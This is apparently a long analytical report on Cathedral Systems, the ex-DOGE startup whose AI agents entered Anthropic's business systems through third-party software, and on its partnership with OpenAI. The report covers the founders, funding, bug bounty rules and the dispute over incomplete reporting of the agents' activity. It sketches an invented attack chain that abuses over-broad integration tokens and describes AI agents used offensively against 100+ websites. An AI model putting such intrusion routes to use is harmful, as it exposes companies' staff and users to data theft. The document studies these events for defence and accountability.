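Blue scores about the same as the ordinary model on this benchmark, but the benchmark covers advanced tasks and Blue is meant for more routine defence. GPT-5.6-Cyber scores higher mostly because it is permitted to do more. On a separate test of exploit development, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that only wants to check and repair its own code may therefore lose little by staying with Blue, but a red team would find Blue nearly useless for offensive work.

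Even with GPT-5.6-Cyber, customers can't look for weak points in production systems, the live ones that serve real users. That restriction would be a problem for a firm whose task is to attack OpenAI's defenses, unless OpenAI lifts it for its own systems or provides copies to attack.

*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the $1 billion pledge on 4 September, two months before the Cathedral announcement. The pledge is in credits for OpenAI's own models, so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion. At the price of the Linux run, the credits would pay for more than 800 searches of that size. They won't pay for people to review the patches, and a small water utility is more likely to lack those people.

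Anthropic has a similar arrangement, the Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals who want to do work that its models would otherwise block. Its Project Glasswing is closer to OpenAI's work with software makers. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Mozilla's result looks much better than the low fix rate in Anthropic's public ledger, probably in part because Mozilla employs engineers who can repair its browser.

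### What outside firms add

A company's own engineers know how a system is supposed to work, which helps them fix it but can stop them from noticing other ways to use it. They also tend to search the part they are responsible for. Attackers have no reason to respect those boundaries, and Hacktron crossed several of them to get from the forum to the code repositories.

Outside firms can also check what the models produce. OpenAI writes that the Trail of Bits engineers who reviewed findings for Patch the Planet compared them with each project's documentation. This matters because a model may report a deliberate feature as a flaw. A program that lets administrators run any command looks dangerous in the code, but the documentation may show that this is its purpose.

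OpenAI began offering its cyber models to outside security firms more widely in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says these partners may use them to find flaws, conduct red teaming, respond to incidents and make repairs, depending on the job. According to Cyber Daily, the partners include large consultancies such as Accenture and PwC, and specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps.

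SpecterOps thus has two connections with OpenAI, which had already hired it in 2025 to attack OpenAI's own systems continuously. Engineers change the code every day, so continuous testing can catch flaws introduced after a sprint ends. A sprint can put far more people to work on a backlog. OpenAI seems to want both, as it made its earlier sprint a permanent operation and is now preparing another.

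Hacktron's 6 November assignment, to test OpenAI's connections to outside services, is narrower. OpenAI reserves Daybreak Red for uses that include this kind of penetration testing. The connections are hard to test from one side because each company may assume that the other checks who is making a request. OpenAI can inspect its own side, but it needs the other company's permission before anyone attacks the other side.

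Cathedral has the broadest role of the three because its researchers will help test fixes as well as look for weaknesses. Outsiders are useful for retesting because they may try a slightly different attack, while the engineer or agent that wrote the patch will tend to repeat the original one and stop when it fails.

How much Cathedral finds that OpenAI has missed will depend partly on the models it uses. Its researchers will use OpenAI's models, which have already searched many of the same systems and may miss the same things again. Hacktron got in using Claude, a competitor's model. However, ARTEMIS outperformed the existing agents it competed with largely because of how its makers organised the work, and Cathedral may bring its own methods of organising the search.

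OpenAI has not said whether Cathedral will see the source code. Access to the code would probably help Cathedral's researchers find more flaws in the same time, but testing without it would give OpenAI a better idea of how far a real intruder could get.

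## Cathedral Systems: founders, investors and business

Cathedral Systems had been in the news for just over three months when OpenAI announced that the startup's researchers would help attack and repair OpenAI's systems. Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, all former DOGE staff, launched the company in 2026. It has published almost nothing about its products, so most of what is publicly known about it comes from press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources.

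### The founders

Kliger, the chief executive, has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. He worked at LinkedIn and spent five years at Databricks, which makes software for storing and analysing large datasets. In 2025 he joined the government, where he was a senior technology adviser at the federal Office of Personnel Management and served on DOGE's team at the Pentagon. There he oversaw the launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. He also contributed to a programme to field large numbers of American-made attack drones quickly.

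On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon announced Kliger as its chief data officer. His official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Gavin Kliger*, describes the job as opening up the department's data for AI development and overseeing its main AI projects. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026) reported that the job also involved working with the leading AI companies. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and Kliger reportedly took part in it.

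It is slightly unclear how long Kliger held the post. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) gives the dates on his LinkedIn page as December to April, so he may have done the job for some months before the Pentagon announced it. He left this senior job in military AI in April. At most about 16 weeks later, on 22 July, Reuters reported that Cathedral, which hopes to sell AI to the military, had raised $160 million.

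Farritor interned at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Before joining DOGE, he was on the team that won the $700,000 Vesuvius Challenge by using AI to read a papyrus scroll charred in a volcanic eruption. In 2024 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of studying.

Elez worked at SpaceX, X and xAI, all Musk companies. He resigned from DOGE in February 2025 after the Wall Street Journal linked him to an anonymous account with racist posts, and Musk soon rehired him. Reuters reported in *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*, carried by KSL, that Kliger had boosted white supremacists and misogynists online. Kliger denies supporting extremists.

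The least is known about Stein. Wright found many LinkedIn profiles under that name but could not connect any of them to Cathedral.

None of the jobs in these accounts was in security research. Kliger worked on large data systems, and Farritor is best known for machine learning. That would have been a serious weakness in a security company a few years ago, but it matters less now that people with no security training can get working exploits from a model. Running many agents at once, merging their findings and discarding the false ones is also partly a data engineering problem. But somebody still has to choose promising targets and recognise when an agent has misunderstood a system, and that usually takes experience.

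### The July funding round

Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, two of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, led the $160 million round at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The round had closed in the preceding weeks, according to ExecutiveBiz, a publication for government contractors that summarised the Reuters story. A headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel, *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup*, gives a lower figure. The round may have grown before it closed, or the lower figure may have been wrong.

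Cathedral's $1.4 billion valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the $160 million that investors paid for part of it. They received about 11.4% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, or about 10.3% if it doesn't.

When the round became public, Cathedral had disclosed no revenue or contracts. The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* concluded that the investors were betting on the founders' government relationships rather than the product's record. That is an inference, and the investors may have seen demonstrations that the public has not, but a company a few months old can't have had much of a record to show them.

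There were also reasons to expect demand. The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in the same month. In August, Sequoia also backed Corma, a startup that trains AI to defend against cyberattacks, in a $60 million investment (Forlini, 2026, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures*). Cathedral's round was more than two and a half times as large.

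Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, represent the two lead investors on Cathedral's board. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes both men as allies of President Trump.

Andreessen also sits on the Defense Policy Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon's leaders. He therefore advises the Pentagon while helping to govern a company that wants its contracts. Before Cathedral's funding became public, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* that Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, and that his disclosure remains sealed. The board does not award contracts, and none of these reports suggests that Andreessen has used his seat to help Cathedral. But while his disclosure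 is sealed, the public can't check how he handles the conflict of interest.

### What Cathedral sells

Cathedral wants to use AI to strengthen the US military's cyber attacks and defenses against adversaries such as China, according to Reuters' unnamed sources. In an offensive operation, the military enters another country's computers to collect intelligence or disable something. Defensive work includes searching the military's own networks for vulnerabilities before an enemy finds them.

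The company's website shows only its name, with no product, price or technical description. The best public example of its technology is the October intrusion at Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into business systems through third-party software.

It is unclear whether Cathedral mainly intends to sell software or a service. If it sells software, military staff could run the agents themselves, and Cathedral could sell the same product to many customers at little extra cost. If its own researchers run the agents, each new job will take more of their time. A $1.4 billion valuation is easier to justify for software. The OpenAI partnership looks more like a service, since Cathedral's staff will do the work using OpenAI's models.

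Cathedral has also been looking for a data centre to buy, or a provider that would supply dedicated computing power. One likely reason is cost. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million in model use, and at that rate the entire $160 million would pay for about 130 searches. A company that plans to search constantly may save money by running its own machines.

Secrecy is probably another reason. A military customer would not want a commercial AI company to see which foreign networks it is studying. Permission is also a problem, since even OpenAI's Daybreak customers are not allowed to probe live systems. Cathedral could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, though that model would be some months behind the best.

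The company's ambitions seem to extend beyond the military. On X, it describes its work as "Securing critical American infrastructure", and private companies own much of that infrastructure, including power stations and hospitals. OpenAI is the first company publicly known to have partnered with it.

### How attack and defense use the same skill

Suppose two people examine the chat service from earlier, in which any user could open a stranger's files. One works for the service and the other for a foreign intelligence agency. Both work out which parts of the service outsiders can reach, look for a place where the server doesn't check who is making a request, and send a test request to see whether they are right. They then know the same thing, and the defender's proof of concept could serve as an early version of the attacker's tool.

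Their work differs after the discovery:

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Reports it to the people who can fix it | Keeps it secret |
| The proof of concept | Uses it to test the patch | Turns it into a tool that works reliably |
| Records of the test | Keeps them so others can check the result | Hides or deletes them |
| The aim | To close the way in everywhere | To keep it open as long as possible |

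Developers of AI models have the same difficulty separating the two uses. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes better cyber skills as both a benefit to defenders and a "dual-use" risk, meaning that the same skills can be used to do harm. One of its measures of these skills was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player typically has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The share of challenges that OpenAI's models solved rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. Those scores are now a year old, but they illustrate the problem because a model that gets better at these challenges becomes more useful to attackers as well as defenders.

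The overlap is only partial. Besides finding flaws, a defender has to repair them without breaking the service and get the fix onto every server, while an attacker has to avoid detection and know which stolen files are worth reading. Cathedral could be very good at finding flaws and still be mediocre at either of these jobs.

The overlap is commercially attractive for a company like Cathedral because it can develop one set of agents for two markets, and what it learns from attacking should help it advise defenders. But the two kinds of customer can want opposite things. Suppose Cathedral's agents find a flaw in a router that both Chinese ministries and American hospitals use. A military customer might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. A hospital would want the manufacturer to fix it within the week, but the fix would also stop the military customer from using the flaw to get into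 the ministries.

Cathedral would need a rule for such cases. It could report every flaw it finds in commercial products, or separate the teams and let each customer decide what happens to the flaws found on its behalf. The second option would leave some hospitals exposed to flaws that Cathedral knows about. Press coverage of the company does not mention such a policy.

### Contracts, staff and research

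At least three federal agencies had contracts with Cathedral by late October, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The company either signed them after the July funding reports or already had some that it had not disclosed. The contracts are better evidence of a real business than the valuation, but a federal contract can be a short trial or a programme lasting years, so the number of agencies is a poor guide to revenue. The agencies may also all be civilian, so this doesn't confirm that the military is a customer yet.

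Cathedral has made few public statements. They include the line on its X profile, Kliger's comments on the OpenAI partnership and a draft report about the Anthropic intrusion, which the Washington Post reviewed. In the partnership announcement, OpenAI said Cathedral brings "differentiated expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses", but it did not explain what those approaches are. OpenAI has presumably seen more of Cathedral's methods than the public has, so its decision to work with the company is some evidence of Cathedral's ability.

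Cathedral does not appear to have published a technical paper, a benchmark result or a tool that other researchers could try. Hacktron published a detailed account of how it got into OpenAI employees' accounts, which lets specialists judge how hard each step was. The makers of ARTEMIS reported their system's false positives as well as its successes. Without similar information from Cathedral, outsiders can't tell how often its agents fail, how much its researchers guide them, or whether the agents do better than the same models used by other people.

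The strongest independent evidence of Cathedral's ability is that Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, although it disputes parts of Cathedral's account. One success against a difficult target shows that the team can do this kind of work, but not how reliably, and a company that sells security testing has an incentive to publicise its best result.

Neither Wright's article nor OpenAI's announcement gives the size of the team, so OpenAI could be getting the four founders and a few engineers, or a team of fifty.

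## How Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The newspaper had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and had a statement from Anthropic. Both companies say the agents got in through business software Anthropic buys from other companies, and Anthropic says it has since closed that entry point. They disagree about how much the intrusion matters and whether Cathedral behaved properly.

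Neither company appears to have published a technical account, so the details come from the Post's story and articles reporting on it. One of the most detailed of these articles is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### From the first attempts to the shutdown

Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. They then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents exploited vulnerabilities in this software and found paths to sensitive data in less than 12 hours.

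| Event | When | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers attack Anthropic's own software without success | Over several days | Anthropic |
| Agents find paths through third-party business software | In under 12 hours | Cathedral |
| Anthropic's monitoring flags some of the activity | Before Cathedral reports it | Anthropic |
| Anthropic cuts off the researchers' access | "The same day" | Anthropic |
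| Cathedral reports its findings to Anthropic and alerts the software's makers | Earlier in October | Cathedral |
| Anthropic informs federal officials | Date not public | Anthropic |
| Anthropic disables the software until its maker confirms a fix | Date not public | Anthropic |
| The Washington Post publishes its story | 26 October | |

凤凰网 dates Cathedral's disclosure to 29 October in its opening line, three days after the Post's story. Further down, the article places it earlier in October, which must be right.

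Anthropic deserves some credit for the detection, but it is hard to say how much, because the spokesperson's statement quoted by Tangermann does not make clear whether the alert or Cathedral's own report led to the shutdown. This matters because a spy would not have sent a report, so Anthropic would have had to rely on the alert.

Testers are also easier to recognise than spies, because the bounty rules that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 require researchers to label their requests with their username on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme. It is not public whether Cathedral's agents did so, or whether such a label would remain on a request that passed through another company's product.

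Cathedral has not named the software, for security reasons. That makes sense while other customers might still be exposed, but it means those customers can't tell from the news whether to check their own records.

### What the agents reached

Cathedral says its agents reached three kinds of data, and Anthropic's statement adds two more:

- transcripts of meetings
- salaries and the details of job offers
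- Slack messages, including discussions of advanced AI models
- business contact details for some customers and partners
- basic records of some user accounts

Anthropic says the researchers reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

The first item on the second list is probably the most important to Anthropic's customers. People tell Claude about their illnesses and paste in their employers' contracts, and a leak of those conversations would have been much worse than a leak of business contacts.

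The word "limited" refers to the number of systems the researchers entered, but a single system can hold years of messages. Neither company has said how many transcripts, messages or records were involved.

Anthropic's research may have been exposed even though its code and weights were not. For example, an engineer might write in a chat that the team tried one training method for two months without success and that another worked within a week. Reading that could save a competitor the two months. We don't know whether the agents opened anything like that, because all that is known from the coverage is that some of the Slack messages were about advanced models.

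A foreign intelligence service could use the salaries and job offers in the personnel data to guess who might feel underpaid. A criminal could use the same data to write a convincing email that appears to come from the personnel department.

### How connected software exposes a company

Anthropic's own software apparently resisted Cathedral for several days, while the products around it resisted for less than a day. A simple invented example shows how that can happen, though it doesn't describe the actual route.

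A company uses three products made by others. Customers book sales calls through a scheduling tool. A meeting-notes service joins the calls and writes transcripts. Staff talk to each other on Slack. To save work, somebody connects them:

| Connection | What staff wanted | What the permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tool to notes service | Order a transcript of each sales call | Open every transcript |
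| Notes service to Slack | Add messages about the customer to the notes | Read every channel |

Each connection relies on a token, a long string of characters that one product stores and sends to the other in place of a password. The person who sets up the connection logs in once and approves it. After that, the products exchange data without anyone logging in.

Suppose the scheduling tool has a flaw that lets an outsider send requests in its name. The outsider requests all transcripts from the notes service, which returns them because the token is valid. Next, the outsider requests notes that include every Slack message mentioning a new model. The notes service fetches these messages with its own Slack access, so the outsider can read them even though the scheduling tool was never given access to Slack.

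Perfecting the company's own code would not have helped, because that code was not involved. Strong logins would not have helped either, because the tokens are used after login. Monitoring could catch this kind of access, but the requests come from an approved product, and the main clue is that the product suddenly reads far more than usual.

If the scheduling tool could have opened only transcripts of calls it had booked, and the notes service could have read only the sales channels, the same flaw would have exposed some sales conversations but nothing about new models. Companies often grant broader permissions because they are quicker to set up and nobody notices the difference until something goes wrong.

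The risk also grows with the number of products a company uses. Suppose each product has a 2% chance in a given year of a flaw that gives access to the company's data, independently of the others. With 20 products, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A large company can easily use more than 100 products, and with 100 the chance is about 87%.

An AI company can't use its own models to repair a flaw found in a supplier's product. It can disconnect the product and wait, as Anthropic did, while the staff who use it find another way to do their work. OpenAI has the same weakness, as Hacktron's route through the community forum showed.

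Before the news came out, an employee who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software while developing dangerous technology, according to 凤凰网. The employee argued that such technology should not start out in a private company's Slack.

### How serious was the finding?

Cathedral's draft report says the defenses around America's most vulnerable technology fall seriously short of what attackers can now do. Yildirim quotes a passage that calls the result a "wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replies that Cathedral has exaggerated what the finding means for national security.

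The Post asked Alex Stamos to review the report. Stamos, the former Facebook security chief and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, now runs information security at the AI company Cognition. He said the researchers had found significant problems. He considered outside applications that connect to a company's systems a general risk that is hard to manage, but said Anthropic had fallen short in handling its software suppliers.

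This is the most useful opinion available, because Stamos had read the draft and works for neither company. It supports Cathedral's view that the flaws are important, but its claim is narrower than Cathedral's, since poor supplier management is a problem that most large companies have in some form and that their security staff should fix.

Cathedral's strongest claim is that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise the "infrastructure" of even the most advanced organisations. The data on the list came from sales, personnel and IT systems. If "infrastructure" means the computers on which Anthropic trains and stores its models, nothing in the public accounts shows that the agents reached it. With more time they might have, for instance by finding a password posted on Slack, but this is a guess, since nobody carried out such an attack.

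Anthropic's reply also has a weakness: the company has not said what the Slack messages contained, though it is in the best position to do so. The national security argument is weak if they covered routine matters such as release dates, but much stronger if they described how an unreleased model was trained.

### Scope and safe harbor

The argument about conduct depends first on the bounty's scope, because the same test can be authorised research on a system within that scope and a break-in on one outside it.

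Anthropic has published two sets of rules, which differ on third-party systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes all systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and refers researchers to those companies' own programmes. The bounty rules of May 2026 contain no such sentence, and a separate list of assets determines which systems they cover.

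It is unclear which document governed Cathedral's work. An older reporting programme on HackerOne contained the same exclusion, but Anthropic (2026) closed it on 7 May and sent researchers to the bounty instead. The exclusion may still have applied, because a contact file on Anthropic's website, valid until 31 December 2026, names the 2025 policy. Under Anthropic's rules for flaws it finds in other people's software, the 2025 policy also covers outside researchers' reports (Anthropic).

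If the exclusion applied, Cathedral went out of scope when it moved from Anthropic's software to its suppliers' software. If only the bounty rules applied, whether Cathedral stayed in scope depends on the list of assets. Those rules offer a discretionary $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix with Anthropic's coordination, which suggests that Anthropic expected some findings of this kind, although the offer may refer mainly to components inside Anthropic's products. Either way, $100 gives researchers little financial incentive to look for a way into the personnel files.

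In the press accounts, Anthropic complains about what Cathedral did inside the systems and what it left out of its report, but not about Cathedral going out of scope.

Anthropic's safe harbor protects only researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic therefore decides whether someone who broke into its own systems qualifies. This is understandable, since few companies would let an outsider decide, but it leaves researchers less certain of protection than the term "safe harbor" suggests.

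Anthropic's promise also binds only Anthropic, which can't waive the rights of the company that makes a scheduling tool. Cathedral needed separate permission to test suppliers' systems, or had to rely on the suppliers' goodwill. The coverage doesn't mention whether the suppliers have programmes of their own.

According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A supplier could still bring a civil suit. HackerOne has since started a safe harbor for people who study flaws in AI systems, but it might not help here, because Cathedral used AI to attack ordinary business software.

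None of the accounts mentions legal action by Anthropic or a supplier.

### Did Cathedral keep to the rules?

Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully comply with the bounty's rules. Cathedral says it followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. The table compares what is publicly known with Anthropic's rules of May 2026, which the company may have changed before October.

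| Rule | What is known about Cathedral's conduct |
|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists | The researchers entered parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral says this was the minimum. |
| Do not access the content of communications, unless by accident | The agents reached Slack messages and meeting transcripts. |
| Do not download or keep data | Unknown |
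| Report any data accessed by accident | Anthropic says Cathedral's account of its activity is incomplete. |
| Do not tell third parties or the public before Anthropic confirms in writing | The Post reviewed a draft, and officials passed the report around. Whether Anthropic had agreed is unknown. |

Cathedral's conduct is hardest to defend under the rule on communications. Its researchers set out to find a path to Slack and then opened messages there, so they did not do so by accident. They could perhaps have proved their access without opening messages, for example by listing a few channel names. Hacktron, which also had to prove its access at OpenAI, submitted a harmless code change and read nothing sensitive.

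In Cathedral's defense, an intruder who moves through several connected products may have to look at what one product returns to find out where it leads next. A rule against looking would make it impossible to demonstrate most chained attacks, which are the kind real intruders use. Anthropic's rules do allow researchers to link several flaws in one report when they need to show the impact.

AI agents make the rule harder to follow. A person can see a list of messages and look away, but an agent takes in the full text of whatever it opens, because that text becomes part of its model's input. If another company hosts the model, the text also passes through that company's servers. It is unclear which models Cathedral used, or whether it told its agents to avoid message contents.

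Much of this dispute arises because Cathedral seems to have done a red team's work with only the permission given to bug bounty hunters. With a contract, the two companies could have agreed beforehand which data the agents might open and whom to call when they got in.

On the public evidence, Cathedral probably broke at least the rule on communications, unless Anthropic gave it permission that neither side has mentioned. How badly it broke the rule depends on how many messages the agents opened.

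### Did Cathedral disclose everything it did?

Anthropic's most serious charge is that Cathedral did not truthfully report everything it did inside the systems. Yildirim presents this as the rule violation Anthropic complained about.

Cathedral reportedly says it accessed as little data as possible. That would not show that it reported everything it accessed, because someone who opens only three files and reports two has still given a false account. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment to the press, so the company may have a better answer that it has not made public.

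The company needs a full list of the systems the agents entered so that it can clean them up and decide which employees or business partners to warn about their data. If a report lists four systems and the agents entered five, the company will check only four and may leave a working token in the fifth.

Cathedral could have left something out accidentally. If dozens of agents run at once, their operators know what happened only from the logs, and a summary of those logs can miss things, especially if another model wrote it. An accidental omission would still be a record-keeping failure, but it would be easier to forgive than concealment.

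Outsiders could settle this by comparing the logs of Cathedral, Anthropic and the suppliers, but none of them are public. Anthropic's accusation deserves some weight because the company can compare Cathedral's report with its own logs. But Anthropic also has a reason to shift attention from its suppliers to Cathedral's behaviour, and it has not given an example of what Cathedral left out.

### The worry about Chinese hackers

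The report reached the US government before the public heard about it. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that it had circulated there and raised national security concerns. According to 凤凰网, the official compared Anthropic's technology to nuclear weapons material and was shocked at how quickly someone could get into the company's sensitive systems. The official reasoned that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do it, the Chinese might not be far behind.

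The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison understates the capabilities of Cathedral, whose "kids" had $160 million and a former chief data officer of the Pentagon. It arguably understates China's capabilities too, since state hackers were breaking into American companies long before language models existed. State hackers can also trick employees and keep what they find, which Anthropic's rules forbid bounty hunters to do.

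Yildirim, citing Reuters, describes a campaign that is better evidence. A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used AI agents that ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks, and got into more than 100 of them. The campaign shows that people outside well-funded American companies can already run this kind of attack, though an ordinary website is presumably an easier target than Anthropic, and the hacker's language doesn't show that they worked for a government.

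Officials mainly fear the theft of trade secrets, which could let Chinese developers copy Anthropic's models and perhaps overtake them. The intrusion is relevant to this fear because of the Slack messages and transcripts. It is less relevant to the theft of a finished model, which would require the weights.

Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral used these flaws. But it also says its monitoring flagged only some of Cathedral's activity, so a more careful intruder might have gone undetected. Anthropic could search old logs once it knew what to look for, but some of the evidence would be in its suppliers' logs, which companies often delete after a few months. Other customers of the same software would have to search their own logs too.

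The official is also not a neutral witness, because the administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic and employs Cathedral as a contractor. Cathedral has its own reasons to stress the threat. Jeans reported for Reuters that Cathedral's business plan was to sell cyber capabilities for use against adversaries such as China.

### What "12 hours" measures

The headline figure of less than 12 hours comes from Cathedral and measures how long its agents took to find paths to sensitive information. Tangermann makes the slightly larger claim that the agents got at the data "all in less than 12 hours", while Yildirim reports only that they found paths to it in that time.

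The reported time seems to exclude several days of failed attempts that Anthropic says came first. If "several" means three, the whole effort took about 84 hours, and the successful part was a seventh of that. Leaving out the failures is fair when measuring how fast the agents could get through the suppliers' software, but not when measuring how long Anthropic as a whole resisted them. The reported time also excludes the time Cathedral spent building its agents.

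The attack may also have taken much more than 12 hours of work. If 50 agents ran in parallel for 12 hours, they would have done 600 agent-hours of work, or 75 eight-hour days for a single agent. Cathedral has not said how many agents it used, what they cost to run, or how much its researchers helped. The decision to give up on Anthropic's own software and try the suppliers was probably the most valuable one of the attack, and a person may well have made it.

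A single success is weak evidence of how Cathedral would do against another company. Cathedral might get into the next one in two hours or fail after a month, depending on which products that company has connected and how broad their permissions are. It is also unclear whether Cathedral tried other companies first. If it attacked ten and got into one, the 12-hour break-in would not be typical of its attempts.

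For the same reason, the number is hard to compare with others. Hacktron reported taking less than 72 hours at OpenAI, measured from its first discovery to a harmless change in OpenAI's code. That makes Cathedral look six times as fast, but the two teams started and stopped timing at different points.

The figure does show that a capable team can find a way into a company through its suppliers between one working day and the next. Many companies review their suppliers' security with a yearly questionnaire, which can identify a supplier with bad habits but can't detect an attack under way.

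It would be more useful for defenders to know how long the agents had access before Anthropic shut them out. "The same day" could mean twenty minutes or most of 24 hours, and an agent can copy a list of salaries in seconds.

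## The case for and against giving Cathedral access to OpenAI

OpenAI announced its partnership with Cathedral a week after the Washington Post reported the Anthropic intrusion. At the time, Anthropic and Cathedral still disagreed about whether Cathedral's researchers had followed the rules. The intrusion is the best evidence that Cathedral can help OpenAI, but it is also a reason to ask how its researchers would behave inside a second AI company.

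### Few people have commented on the partnership

The only clearly critical coverage appears to be an article by Wright for the technology site Gizmodo. Wright calls Cathedral "shadowy" and reviews the founders' pasts, but concedes that OpenAI "needs all the help it can get" and does not argue that it should end the partnership. The headline describes OpenAI as hiring the former DOGE staff, though the text correctly describes a partnership.

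Other outlets reported the news without judging it. EconoTimes also included Reuters' account of earlier security worries at OpenAI. *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作*, a short item from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, repeated the announcement and mentioned OpenAI's $1 billion pledge.

Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, seems to be the only named person outside OpenAI to have praised the arrangement. In a statement that OpenAI published, he calls its approach "an important example" and adds, "Every company should be thinking about how to put these capabilities to work." He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, because Cathedral would have many more customers if every company followed his advice.

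The better-known remarks about Cathedral concern Anthropic, not OpenAI. Alex Stamos, the security chief who reviewed Cathedral's draft report, criticised how Anthropic manages its suppliers, and an unnamed official worried about Chinese hackers. Someone can think that Cathedral found serious problems at Anthropic and still not want its researchers in another company's systems.

The lack of criticism doesn't show much support for the plan either, since OpenAI's post was short, gave no start date or terms, and came out the day before the US midterm elections.

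### What OpenAI could gain

Cathedral got into the business systems of Anthropic, which knows a great deal about AI and security, and Anthropic confirmed it. Few other firms OpenAI could choose have a comparable public result. Cathedral's route also matters because OpenAI has the same kind of weakness. In July, Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through a forum that another company hosts.

However, four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI assigned Hacktron to test its connections to outside services. If Cathedral doesn't test those connections, OpenAI won't be using it for what it is known to do well. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success.

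An outside firm can also make a problem harder to ignore. According to EconoTimes, the sources who told Reuters about early security worries at OpenAI also said extra controls could take engineering time, slow work and complicate plans to go public. An employee who proposes such a control has to argue with colleagues who want to ship a product, but an outsider who has just read those colleagues' files has an easier time convincing them. Cathedral also has a reason to soften its criticism, since it presumably wants OpenAI to remain a partner.

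Inviting in people who find flaws is common practice, and OpenAI has done it before. Hacktron's researchers broke into staff accounts, reported how they had done it and became partners less than four months later. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its work with government institutes in the US and Britain on the secure deployment of AI. Hacktron is the closer precedent, but OpenAI had seen for itself how Hacktron's researchers behaved once they were inside, whereas with Cathedral it has to rely on a disputed account of what happened at a competitor.

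While he was the Pentagon's chief data officer, Kliger took part in official exercises on what would follow if foreign powers obtained research from leading American AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The Trump administration is also working with Cathedral to simulate AI-related conflicts. This experience could help the researchers choose realistic targets.

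Another argument for the partnership, which OpenAI has not made, is that Cathedral might have attacked OpenAI anyway. 凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cathedral targeted Anthropic to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. If so, OpenAI was an obvious next target, and Cathedral could have tried to break into its systems under the public bug bounty. Cathedral would then have chosen the timing, and a newspaper might have read the draft report. Under a contract, OpenAI can at least decide what the researchers may open and what happens to their notes.

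### The founders' record with government data

DOGE staff worked inside federal agencies with databases on large numbers of people, and their access led to privacy lawsuits. The objection to giving Cathedral access is that OpenAI holds the private conversations of hundreds of millions of users and should not let in people who learned to handle sensitive data at DOGE.

DOGE's conduct as an organisation is distinct from the conduct of these four people. A court ruling on DOGE's access mainly decides whether an agency was allowed to grant it, so a ruling against the agency would not show that a particular engineer copied or leaked anything. Much of the public anger at DOGE is also about jobs. Wright writes that it pushed out more than 250,000 government workers, which is a reason to dislike the organisation, but OpenAI can learn little from it about data security.

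The allegations against Marko Elez are more specific. Press reports have accused him of mishandling data at the Treasury and of exposing a private key that gave access to the models of xAI, Musk's AI company. If the reports are accurate, his conduct matters more to OpenAI than anything else in the founders' pasts, because red teams regularly come across personal records and keys. The two allegations would show different things about him, since programmers often publish keys by accident, while someone who breaks an agency's rules for handling personal data has usually had those rules explained. Personal data is also harder to get back, whereas a company can cancel an exposed key within minutes.

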